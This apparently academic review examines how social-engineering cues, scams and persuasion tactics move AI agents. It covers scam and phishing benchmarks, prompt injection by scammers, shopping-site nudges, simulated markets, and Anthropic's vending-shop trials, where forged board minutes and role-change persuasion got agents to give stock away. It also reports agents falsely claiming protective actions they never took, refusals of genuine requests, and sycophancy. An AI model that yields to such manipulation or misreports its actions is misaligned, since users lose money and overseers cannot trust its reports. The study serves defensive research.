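*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), a follow-up with 1,080 test units, placed the same model in a network of twelve agents, where a misleading report could reach an agent through other agents doing honest work. In a comparison that resembles the conformity experiments, the agent saw three reports based on a single unsupported source, either all from one publisher or from several. It wrongly verified the claim in 75.0% of cases with one publisher and 78.3% with several, a difference well within chance, though half the tasks were already at the ceiling and could not show an increase. As in Hu and Qu's experiment, repeated text had most of its effect without a visible group behind it.

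Letting agents publish their reports didn't spread the errors further either. With or without publication, 40.0% of downstream agents had a violation, though agents could message each other privately in both versions.

Invalid decisions fell from 14.4% to 8.1% when corrections named the later reports that relied on the discredited source, even though the same agents received a correction in both versions. Coordinators still made unauthorised requests in 90 of 90 cases after every kind of correction, including those that restated what the user had allowed. In the first study, a package that included similar instructions had cut violations to 15%. The packages and tasks differed, but even a single model did not respond consistently to being told its limits.

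### Scams that last a whole conversation

Boots isolated single cues on one model, whereas *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests many models against full scams. Its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, are set in a simulated world of more than 30 applications for payments, shopping, work and other daily activities. GPT-5.4 plays the scammer, following a script that people wrote with advice from anti-fraud specialists. It contacts the agent through ordinary messages, often posing as a relative or colleague, and typically works up from small requests to large ones. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or leaks sensitive information.

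All 11 models fell for some attacks. In Chinese, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B. Agents rarely checked what they were told. Even DeepSeek-v4, which had the highest verification rate, verified only 31.6% of the claims it had a chance to check. The standard instructions required every agent to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the low rates.

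Checking the story didn't always protect the agent, because at the hardest of the four difficulty levels, accomplices answered its calls and confirmed the story. In one such task, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, received false confirmation, and sent $6,550 in six payments. He and colleagues report that attack success rose sharply between the second and third levels, where honest verification became unavailable, and they conclude that verification is the main defence. However, at the third level the scammer also knew more about the user, and the scripts had five to eight steps instead of one to three. Any of these changes could have caused the increase.

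Agents also claimed to have taken protective steps that they never took, such as calling the police. Across the 160 Chinese tasks, an LLM judge counted 54 unfounded claims of action by GPT-6, 195 by Claude Opus 4.6 and 287 by Gemini 3.1. He et al. infer that much of Opus's apparent safety was only verbal. The count doesn't quite establish this, because it also includes false claims to have sent money. But a researcher who read only the agent's messages would overestimate how well it had protected the user.

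### The same models in two languages

GPT-6 was tested only on the Chinese tasks, so ten models can be compared across languages. The next table shows attack success under social pressure alone, then with embedded instructions added. These are commands the scammer inserts into the conversation to override the agent's rules (prompt injection).

| Model | Chinese, social (%) | Chinese, with instructions (%) | English, social (%) | English, with instructions (%) |
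|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9 | 42.5 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 72.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1 | 70.6 | 39.4 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 78.8 |
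| Seed 2.0 | 79.4 | 85.6 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

Under social pressure alone, the Chinese and English rankings have a rank correlation of .79 (approximate 95% interval .33 to .95), almost entirely because of the gap between a stronger and a weaker group of models. The same five models had the lowest rates in both languages. The five weaker models kept the same order except that the last two changed places, while the order within the stronger group tended to reverse (correlation −.60).

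Some of that reshuffling is noise, since the four best English rates lie within 4.3 points of one another and each has a margin of error of almost 8 points. GPT-5.4's rise from 18.1% to 43.1% is much too large to be noise. The falls for Gemini 3.1 and MiniMax 2.7 are also too large, though by less. He and colleagues conclude that resistance depends on language, but the difference could come from the scenarios as much as the language. The team wrote the Chinese and English tasks separately instead of translating them, and each set has its own characters, applications and social customs. In workplace scenarios, for example, attack success averaged 31.7% in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

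So the benchmark can distinguish a very vulnerable model from a fairly resistant one, whichever set of tasks is used, but it can't reliably rank two resistant models by safety.

### Social pressure and embedded instructions

The effect of adding embedded instructions varied widely. In Chinese, it raised attack success by 50.7 points on GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 19.4 points on Opus 4.6. He and colleagues suggest that Opus detected the instructions and then responded more cautiously to the whole conversation. They describe defence against social engineering and defence against technical attacks as orthogonal, meaning that a model's strength in one does not predict its strength in the other.

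The table doesn't show that the two defences are "orthogonal", because no condition used embedded instructions alone. The rates with and without these instructions have a rank correlation of .83 in Chinese and about .77 in English, far from the zero that "orthogonal" implies. But both conditions include the same kind of social pressure, which would produce a correlation even if the defences were unrelated. Testing whether the defences are distinct (their discriminant validity) requires an attack that uses embedded instructions without a social story.

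The change that the instructions cause is more informative. Nine of the ten models moved in the same direction in both languages, and the sizes of the changes have a rank correlation of .92 between languages (approximate interval .67 to .98). Models already near 80% or 90% had little room to rise, which could inflate the agreement, but among the six with more room, only the last two in the ranking swapped places between languages. This is closer to a stable susceptibility than anything else in the benchmark, but it is a response to commands rather than to a persuasion principle.

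The measured effect also depends on whether the outcome is attack success or money lost. In Chinese, adding instructions made six models fall for more attacks but lose less money on average. Qwen3-8B's average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891 per task, while its attack success rose slightly. He et al. think the instructions cut short the slow build-up to larger payments.

### Why a full scam cannot identify the principle

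SEA's scammer combines impersonation, authority, urgency, emotional appeals and small first payments. If the agent pays, the cause could have been any one of these tactics or only their combination. The benchmark therefore measures overall vulnerability, which is useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a bank account, but it doesn't measure how much any single principle increases compliance.

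Counting the tactics in the transcripts wouldn't solve this. The scammer changes approach after a refusal, for instance from urgency to emotional pressure, and gives up after five refusals in a row. The scammer therefore uses the later tactics more on resistant models, which would make those tactics look ineffective even if they worked as well as the first ones.

Attack success also depends on the agent's ordinary willingness to pay, so part of what looks like resistance to manipulation is a reluctance to do anything with money. He and colleagues gave each model 40 genuine requests per language. In Chinese, models that completed more of these also fell for more attacks (rank correlation .84), but the correlation was only .16 in English. GPT-5.4, the most resistant of the ten models in Chinese, completed only 27.5% of the genuine requests.

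A model's benchmark score also depends on the attack scripts. When language models rather than people wrote the attack tasks, the highest success rate against Qwen3-8B was 31.3%, compared with 84.3% for the human scripts.

Two other studies come closer to separating the principles. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often persuasive text on copies of six popular websites diverted an agent to a hostile page. It combined each of Cialdini's seven principles with each of five technical methods. The text diverted the six models tested 25% of the time on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

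Every principle appeared equally often, so each one's success rate can be calculated from its share of the successes. Social proof and consistency (the commitment principle) each succeeded about 32% of the time, authority and scarcity 24%, and unity 18%. The most successful principle varied by model. For example, it was authority for DeepSeek-R1 and reciprocity for Gemini 2.5 Flash. There was no version without a principle, so these rates don't show how much any principle increased success. Page design mattered more than the principle. In a controlled comparison on three models, agents followed a button 46–66% of the time and a text link 6–9%.

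The other study, *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), labelled the persuasion principles in 180 scam emails that six email agents had handled. Agents missed more scams when an email presented its request as part of existing work, which the researchers classed as commitment (a correlation of .24). They missed fewer when it used authority (−.15) or urgency (−.20). Differences between agents could produce some of these associations, because the researchers had tailored the emails to each agent.

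A small follow-up experiment gave a similar result. Removing the commitment framing from a set of emails raised GPT-5.4's detection rate from 25% to 58% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 67% to 92%. When authority and urgency replaced the commitment framing, both agents detected every email. The published rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so each is probably based on about a dozen emails. The result fits Meincke and Shapiro's comment that newer models resist obvious pressure, since a request that continues ordinary work may not look like pressure.

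Commitment worked well in all three studies that distinguish between principles, as it did in the Wharton experiments. But it took a different form in each study. It was a sentence about a past agreement in Boots's testbed, a template on a web page in the second study, and a tone of ongoing work in the third. Like the Wharton rankings, these results are evidence about the principle and not about any one model.

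### How far instructions and training change the score

A characteristic of the model itself should persist when the system prompt changes (the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation). He et al. added five security rules to the system prompts of two models. In Chinese, the attack success rate fell from 61.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5 and from 18.1% to 0.6% (one task in 160) for GPT-5.4. In English, the rate for GPT-5.4 fell from 43.1% to 16.3%.

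The rules helped much less when the scammer also used embedded instructions. With the rules in place, 45.0% of these attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.4 in Chinese, and in English the success rate fell only from 72.5% to 70.6%. The rules' effect on genuine requests also varied by model. GLM-5's judgement improved, as it verified and then completed 82.5% of genuine Chinese requests, up from 10%, but GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 55% of them, up from 45%.

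*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) found even larger effects in 220,000 trials in which 11 models, each under 10 system prompts, decided whether to trust an email. GPT-4o mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. Under many of the prompts, the 11 models differed from each other less than GPT-4o mini differed across prompts. Models also responded differently to the same instruction. Permission to override the usual rule led one model to block 2.6 percentage points more legitimate emails and another to block 65 points more.

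1Password created the test that Meller describes, which put eight models through 30 workplace scenarios, mostly involving phishing links and exposed passwords. The models' safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%, then rose to between 95% and 99% after each model received about 1,200 words of general security advice. These results need some caution because 1Password sells a password manager and wrote both the benchmark and the advice.

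The models stayed in a similar order after the advice (rank correlation .76), although GPT-5.2 dropped from second to fifth. Most neighbouring scores after the advice differ by less than the variation between repeated runs, and all are close to the ceiling, so harder scenarios might separate the models again. But a page or two of text reduced a 57-point difference to 5 points, which makes susceptibility a weak trait here even if the order holds. Reports of an agent's susceptibility score need to include the system prompt as well as the model.

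Training is a more lasting change because it alters the model itself. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B against a scammer that kept revising its attacks, rewarding the agent for checking claims and penalising risky payments. On the benchmark's tasks, which they kept out of training, attack success fell from 84.3% to 38.8% in Chinese and from 90.0% to 41.3% in English. The trained agent still completed 87.5% of genuine Chinese requests, and in most cases it verified them first. However, GPT-5.4 played the scammer in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning that model's style. When the scammer added embedded instructions, the trained agent still fell for 51.3% of attacks in Chinese and 53.1% in English.

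## Simulated markets and real deployments

Two standard examples of Cialdini's principles, waiters giving diners mints and the rush for the last Concorde tickets, come from selling. An agent that shops for someone reads the same badges, endorsements and low-stock warnings that sellers write for people. Shopping also suits controlled experiments, because a researcher can offer two similar products and attach a cue to only one. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have also let models run real shops, where customers tried whatever tactics they liked, without a control condition.

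### Nudges in a points game

A nudge steers a choice through the way options are presented, without removing any of them. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight older models on a game that psychologists had already run with people. The player chooses one of several baskets containing prizes of different values. The quantity of each prize is hidden, but the player can spend points to reveal a quantity before choosing.

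Offering one basket as the default raised the share of people who chose it from 51% to 88%. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose that basket about as often as people did when there was no default, and every time when it was the default. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the default about 90% of the time, close to the human rate. In another version, the game suggested a random basket at the start and revealed its largest quantity for free. People chose the suggested basket 37% of the time, and the models chose it 62–99% of the time. A player who ignored the suggestion would choose that basket about 17% of the time.

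The models weren't hypersensitive in every case. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, 34% of people switched to it, but Gemini 1.5 Flash switched in only 13% of trials and o3-mini in 15%. When the game made one type of prize cheaper to inspect, most models inspected that type first less often than people did.

A strong response to a nudge also isn't always a mistake. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and the models that always accepted it earned 179.5 points, compared with 174.9 for people, a difference that could be due to chance. But the early suggestions lowered GPT-4o's earnings from about 171 points, which matched people's, to less than 159, while people's earnings hardly changed.

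### Choosing between two products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic task. On a copy of a shopping site, an agent compared two products from the same category and put one in its cart. The researchers placed one of ten short messages under the title of the first or second product, or showed no message. The messages cited experts or popularity, claimed scarcity, offered an incentive or mentioned a drawback. The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products, then repeated the experiment with pairs that had the same rating, and again with pairs that had the same rating and price. Thirty people also made the choices, but only in the first version.

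The table shows how much a message changed the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, for eight of the models and for people:

| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
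| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, often by a factor of three to ten. This overstates the results for the messages. On ordinary product pairs, the only ones people saw, eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people did, and the median model's effect was 8.8 points. The human figure is also imprecise, since its significance level implies a 95% interval from near zero to at least 17 points. The models' largest effects come from matched pairs, where little else separated the products, so people might have responded more strongly too.

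The evidence for the claim is stronger for ratings. A higher rating made people about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, a difference that could be due to chance, but it made most models 30–80 points more likely to do so. This also helps explain why o3's response to the messages grew so much. On ordinary pairs, o3 nearly always chose the higher-rated product, so a message could rarely change its choice.

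Some models with low scores weren't resisting anything. GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product it viewed first almost regardless of ratings, prices or messages.

Even so, this experiment gives better evidence than most of stable differences between models, because it compares 17 of them. The models ranked similarly on ordinary product pairs and on pairs matched for rating and price, with a rank correlation of .81 (approximate 95% interval .54 to .93), even though the products differed. However, both sets used the same ten messages, website and task. The messages' average effects ranged from negligible to over 50 points. The most effective message said a product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, and it also seems to account for much of the effect on humans.

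A reviewer's endorsement can be a good reason to buy something, and a two-for-one offer certainly can. The average therefore mixes the effects of influence cues with those of useful information. In a further test on six models, Cherep and colleagues told the agent what its user cared about. The messages had almost no effect when the agent was told that the user distrusted experts, and it followed them almost every time when told that the user valued expert advice. Without such instructions, an agent has to infer how much weight its user would give an endorsement.

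### Putting a price on a cue

When two products differ only in a cue, a model may choose the one with the cue every time, which creates a ceiling effect. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) avoided this by raising the price of the product with the cue until the model chose it only half the time. They call this premium the cue's price-equivalent. A price-equivalent of 13% means that the cue offsets a price increase of about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

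At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time under six cues, but the price-equivalents of those cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The two measures can also rank cues differently. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with a warning that few items were left 95% of the time, and a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers 72% of the time (against a rival described as returned by one in ten). But it switched away from the scarce product at a premium of 1.6%, and from the favourably framed one only at 22.3%.

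The next table gives price-equivalents for headphones, as percentages of the base price. "Social proof" is a claim of more than 10,000 customers, and "framing" is the statement about buyers who keep the product. The second column shows how often the model chose the more expensive of two identical products when the price gap was 10%.

| Model | Picks dearer twin (%) | Social proof | Authority | Scarcity | Framing |
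|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 12.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 18 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 or less | 7.6 |
| Nova Micro | 44 | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | over 110 |

Llama and GPT-4o responded similarly to popularity and expertise, but only GPT-4o responded to the framing. Claude Sonnet avoided the scarce product, choosing it 19% of the time at equal prices. A single susceptibility score would hide these differences, and Buecheler and colleagues decline to produce one.

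Price-equivalents depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, still preferred some products at more than twice the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time. Its very high price-equivalents may therefore reflect low sensitivity to price more than the strength of the cue. Claude Sonnet's low price-equivalent for authority partly reflects its strong sensitivity to price, since it did favour the endorsed product when prices were equal.

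For GPT-4o, the results barely changed when Buecheler and colleagues switched from headphones to coffee machines. Social proof moved from 12.9% to 15.0%, authority from 19.8% to 21.6% and scarcity from 1.6% to 1.5%. Wording mattered more, since "a popular choice" was worth 0.7% and a claim to be the best seller with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%. An endorsement from audio experts was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine, so GPT-4o apparently took the experts' field into account. Format can also matter. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, social proof was worth 2.0% when the products were presented as ordinary text and 10.8% when they were presented as structured data.

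The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would pay more or less than these models for the same claims. It also used only six pairs of products per category for each cue, so the exact percentages are less certain than the 113,472 trials suggest.

### False claims in a simulated market

In those experiments, the researchers treated every claim as true. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) let sellers lie in a simulated market built at Microsoft Research. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Each customer's agent had to find a business that met all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

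To test manipulation, the researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones. One used fake credentials, such as a restaurant award. Another used invented reviews and customer numbers (social proof), and a third warned of contamination at rival businesses (loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains). The last two contained embedded instructions. The researchers measured how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business, averaged over five runs.

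Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also mostly steady, although strong embedded instructions affected Gemini in the restaurant market. Fake credentials and social proof led two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to pay manipulative businesses more. Embedded instructions often diverted every payment by these two models and GPT-4o. The paper says that GPT-4o was also vulnerable to the psychological tactics, but Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a blog post about the same experiments, reports that weakness only for the two small models. Qwen3-14B paid manipulative businesses very little, but it rarely managed to pay anyone, so its result is not evidence that it resisted manipulation.

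GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted persuasion in the simulated market, but on the shopping site messages shifted their choices by about 30 points on ordinary pairs. One likely reason is that the market gave agents a precise goal. An award doesn't help an agent find the cheapest restaurant with outdoor seating, but it is relevant to an agent told only to pick the better product. The market experiment also had so few payments and runs that it could have missed small effects.

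Replying quickly helped sellers more than most persuasion did. Every working model favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and the third only rarely. A seller's success in such a market is therefore poor evidence of persuasion unless the researcher controls the order of offers.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up by Huang, Payne and colleagues, looked beyond the tactics that work on people. They generated about 30,000 bargaining strategies, many based on absurd pretexts, from unrelated encyclopedia articles and gave them to a buyer negotiating for coffee beans. As the seller, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When GPT-5 played both sides without being given a strategy, neither side made a loss in 1,000 rounds. Huang and colleagues report that the models handled familiar tactics well,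 including appeals to authority, and sometimes named them in their reasoning.

They suggest that safety training covers the tricks people would fall for and leaves gaps elsewhere. This is plausible, but they don't report a loss rate for familiar tactics on the same scale, so the size of the difference is unknown. For GPT-5, the difference can't be large in absolute terms, because even the odd strategies failed 99.5% of the time. Still, a list of human persuasion principles may miss some of what influences a model.

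### A real shop run by a model

In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real stock and money in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, named Claudius for the project, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack.

Anthropic reports that staff talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and giving away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It still refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances. Its willingness to grant discounts was evidently a poor predictor of how it would respond to dangerous requests.

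Persuasion explains only some of the losses. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online, and it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many of these cubes, which it then priced below what it had paid. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, but it's impossible to tell from the shop's accounts which losses came from that tendency and which came from ordinary incompetence.

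The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and part of the generosity shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled.

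The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because the model, tools, instructions and management all changed. Anthropic credits the new procedures for checking prices and delivery times more than it credits the chief executive. Staff also grew tired of asking the shop for deals, which could by itself have reduced the number of discounts.

Claudius also remained easy to mislead in other ways. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company supported one option. Claudius believed this, and later announced that a member of staff had been elected as the real chief executive. The claim resembles social proof, but it was also false evidence about how people had voted, and one incident isn't enough to tell which of the two mattered.

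### The newsroom trial

Anthropic next offered the shop to a less friendly group, the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. In a Journal article republished by To Vima, the reporter Joanna Stern describes three weeks with the machine in late 2025. The first version, which used Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few colleagues had access. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another told it that charging broke a company rule he had invented, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

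The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its manager. It refused to cut prices for a while. Then a journalist supplied forged company papers and board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority, and after some discussion the two agents made everything free again. False credentials had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated market, but there it was buying from a business that made its claims in a fixed description, while people in the newsroom could keep trying and change tactics after each refusal.

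Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the accumulated messages may have made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals, and Anthropic added that this version had fewer safeguards than the public one. Stern's account doesn't provide enough evidence to test either explanation. The forged minutes were also more than an influence cue, because following them might have been correct if they had been genuine. Part of the model's failure was therefore not checking them.

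### Why field cases don't give a rate

These cases show that people can talk a working agent into giving away money and goods, but not how often an attempt succeeds. If 70 journalists made five attempts each, and each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 97%. An agent that refuses almost every time can therefore still fail badly, and reports of such experiments tend to focus on the failures.

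The press sometimes reports refusals too. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, a boutique where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. NBC News (2026) reports that when a reporter asked for a discount on a candle, Luna said no, even for first-time customers. This refusal doesn't show that Luna is harder to persuade than Claudius was, because neither it nor Claudius's free PlayStation gives a failure rate. To calculate one, the operators would have to count every request, including the refused ones. To measure how much a persuasion cue raises that rate, they would also have to randomly assign which requests include the cue.

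## Competing explanations of why a cue moves a model

Two models can yield to the same cue equally often for different reasons, and their susceptibility scores then mean different things. Researchers have offered four main explanations. They are compatible, and each may account for part of the effect.

Meincke and colleagues favour imitation as the explanation, and call the resulting behaviour "parahuman" because it resembles human behaviour without requiring human experience. In human writing, people defer to experts, return favours and go easier on members of their own group, so a model that learns to predict this writing also learns that such cues tend to come before agreement. Geng and colleagues likewise describe susceptibility as social calibration absorbed from human text. Meincke and colleagues add that human raters reward polite and cooperative replies, which may also train a model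 to comply.

On the evidence account, a cue is information about who is asking and why. A professor's claim is more likely to be true than a stranger's, so giving it more weight is partly reasonable. On the continuation account, a model extends the pattern already in its context. A model that has answered a sensitive question answers the next because the conversation now looks like one in which such questions get answers, and it doesn't need a motive to be consistent.

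| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Cues already work on a model trained only to predict text, and work best where human writing links the cue to agreement |
| Approval | Yielding appears, or grows sharply, when training on human preferences begins |
| Evidence | The response depends on how reliable the source is, and a source that is usually wrong pushes the model away from its claim |
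| Continuation | The same words have the same effect whoever they come from, even if they come from nobody |

### Surveys of people and surveys of AIs

If, as Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan, a survey of people moves models and a survey of AIs does not, then pure continuation is wrong, because the two messages differ only in who answered the survey. But the remark is consistent with both imitation and evidence. A model could be imitating human writing, which contains far more examples of people following other people than of people following AIs, or it might reasonably treat people as better judges of what is acceptable.

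Other comparisons of human and AI sources conflict. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, four models saw earlier answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. They followed the human experts most, including when the experts were wrong. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but preferred the algorithm when they had to bet on one of them. Even on the task where this preference was weakest, predicting heart disease, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%. They also picked the more accurate source more often when it was the algorithm. So it matters whether a researcher asks a model whom it trusts or makes it choose, and these studies don't establish a general preference for human sources.

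### When yielding appears in training

A few developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training, which allow a direct test of the approval account. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each main training stage: text prediction (which produces the base model), fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training. Their three sycophancy tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a rebuttal, how often it agreed with the user's stated opinions, and how much its advice flattered the user or spared their feelings.

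| Test | Model | Base (%) | After example conversations (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
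| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after training on example conversations was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

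This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence against approval as a source in general, because developers also choose the example conversations, and some of those may come from assistants that had already had preference training. The base scores also need careful interpretation. A model choosing at random would score 50% on the two-option opinion test. The rebuttal test has no neutral condition, so it also counts answers that a model would have changed without pressure.

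*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Haonan Huang and Chengkun Cai, measures how much more often a model drops a verdict on a moral question after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. This comparison excludes changes the model would have made without hearing an opposing opinion. The study covered 741 checkpoints of 30 models. Most of the models already yielded before they were fine-tuned on conversations. Between the base and final versions, yielding rose in some models and fell in others, and the median size of the change was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

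But the effect did not always come from ordinary text. On OLMo-3 7B it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began mixing instructions and answers into the pretraining data. On Apertus 8B it stayed low through 15 trillion tokens, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during training on the example conversations. The imitation account therefore seems to need narrowing, since examples of people deferring to each other in books and forums may matter less than examples of assistants deferring to users.

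Later training has a bigger influence on which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict each released model's pattern of yielding across 240 questions from its earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how the checkpoint answered without pressure. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Base models had a median score of 0.03. In the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 families, checkpoints scored 0.39 to 0.89 after training on example conversations, and 0.78 to 0.97 after the preference stage in most recipes that had one. The last range is high partly because little training followed that stage.

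The same cue can affect models built on the same base quite differently. One question concerned a narrator who had put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When an opposing opinion was added, the probability that Hermes 3 would drop its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own assistant, built on the same Llama 3.1 base, the probability rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

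Both of those studies concern yielding to a user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) also varied the source of a claim, which properly tests the evidence account. The study gave 13 checkpoints from five families of small models multiple-choice questions with one added sentence, such as a professor's statement that the answer is B.

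Their measure separates the model's initial lead from the push of the added sentence, which a flip rate mixes together. The lead is the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the suggested one. The push is how much the added sentence reduces that lead. The answer flips only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a sentence has a push of 3. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 88% and the suggested one 12% has a lead of 2, so its answer flips. A model that gives them 99.75% and 0.25% has a lead of 6, and after the same push it still gives its own answer a probability of 95%.

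Fine-tuning and preference training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, while accuracy mostly changed by a few points. The finished models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, even though cues moved them at least as much.

Some of the results look like sensible reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence should shift the log-odds by the same amount however confident the reasoner already was. Within each checkpoint, the push varied by no more than a factor of two or three while the lead grew several-fold. Base models also ranked sources much as the finished models trained from them did. In ten chosen comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, the direction agreed in 196 of 200 cases. This is the best evidence that a ranking of sources comes from pretraining, as the imitation explanation predicts.

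The unreliable stranger is harder for the evidence account to explain. Yao and colleagues described the stranger as getting such questions wrong almost every time. If that means 95% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, the stranger names B with probability 0.05 when B is correct and about 0.32 when any one of the other options is correct. Hearing "B" should therefore cut the odds of B roughly sixfold, but the claim raised them on every checkpoint and dataset. Even a sentence noting that B was one of the listed options had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. A large part of the effect seems to come from the letter being in the prompt, as the continuation account predicts.

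The results were different in conversation. When the user doubted a correct answer without offering an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every fine-tuned checkpoint gave up more answers than its base model did, at every level of confidence. Tülu 3 gave up the most right after training on example conversations, and fewer after preference training.

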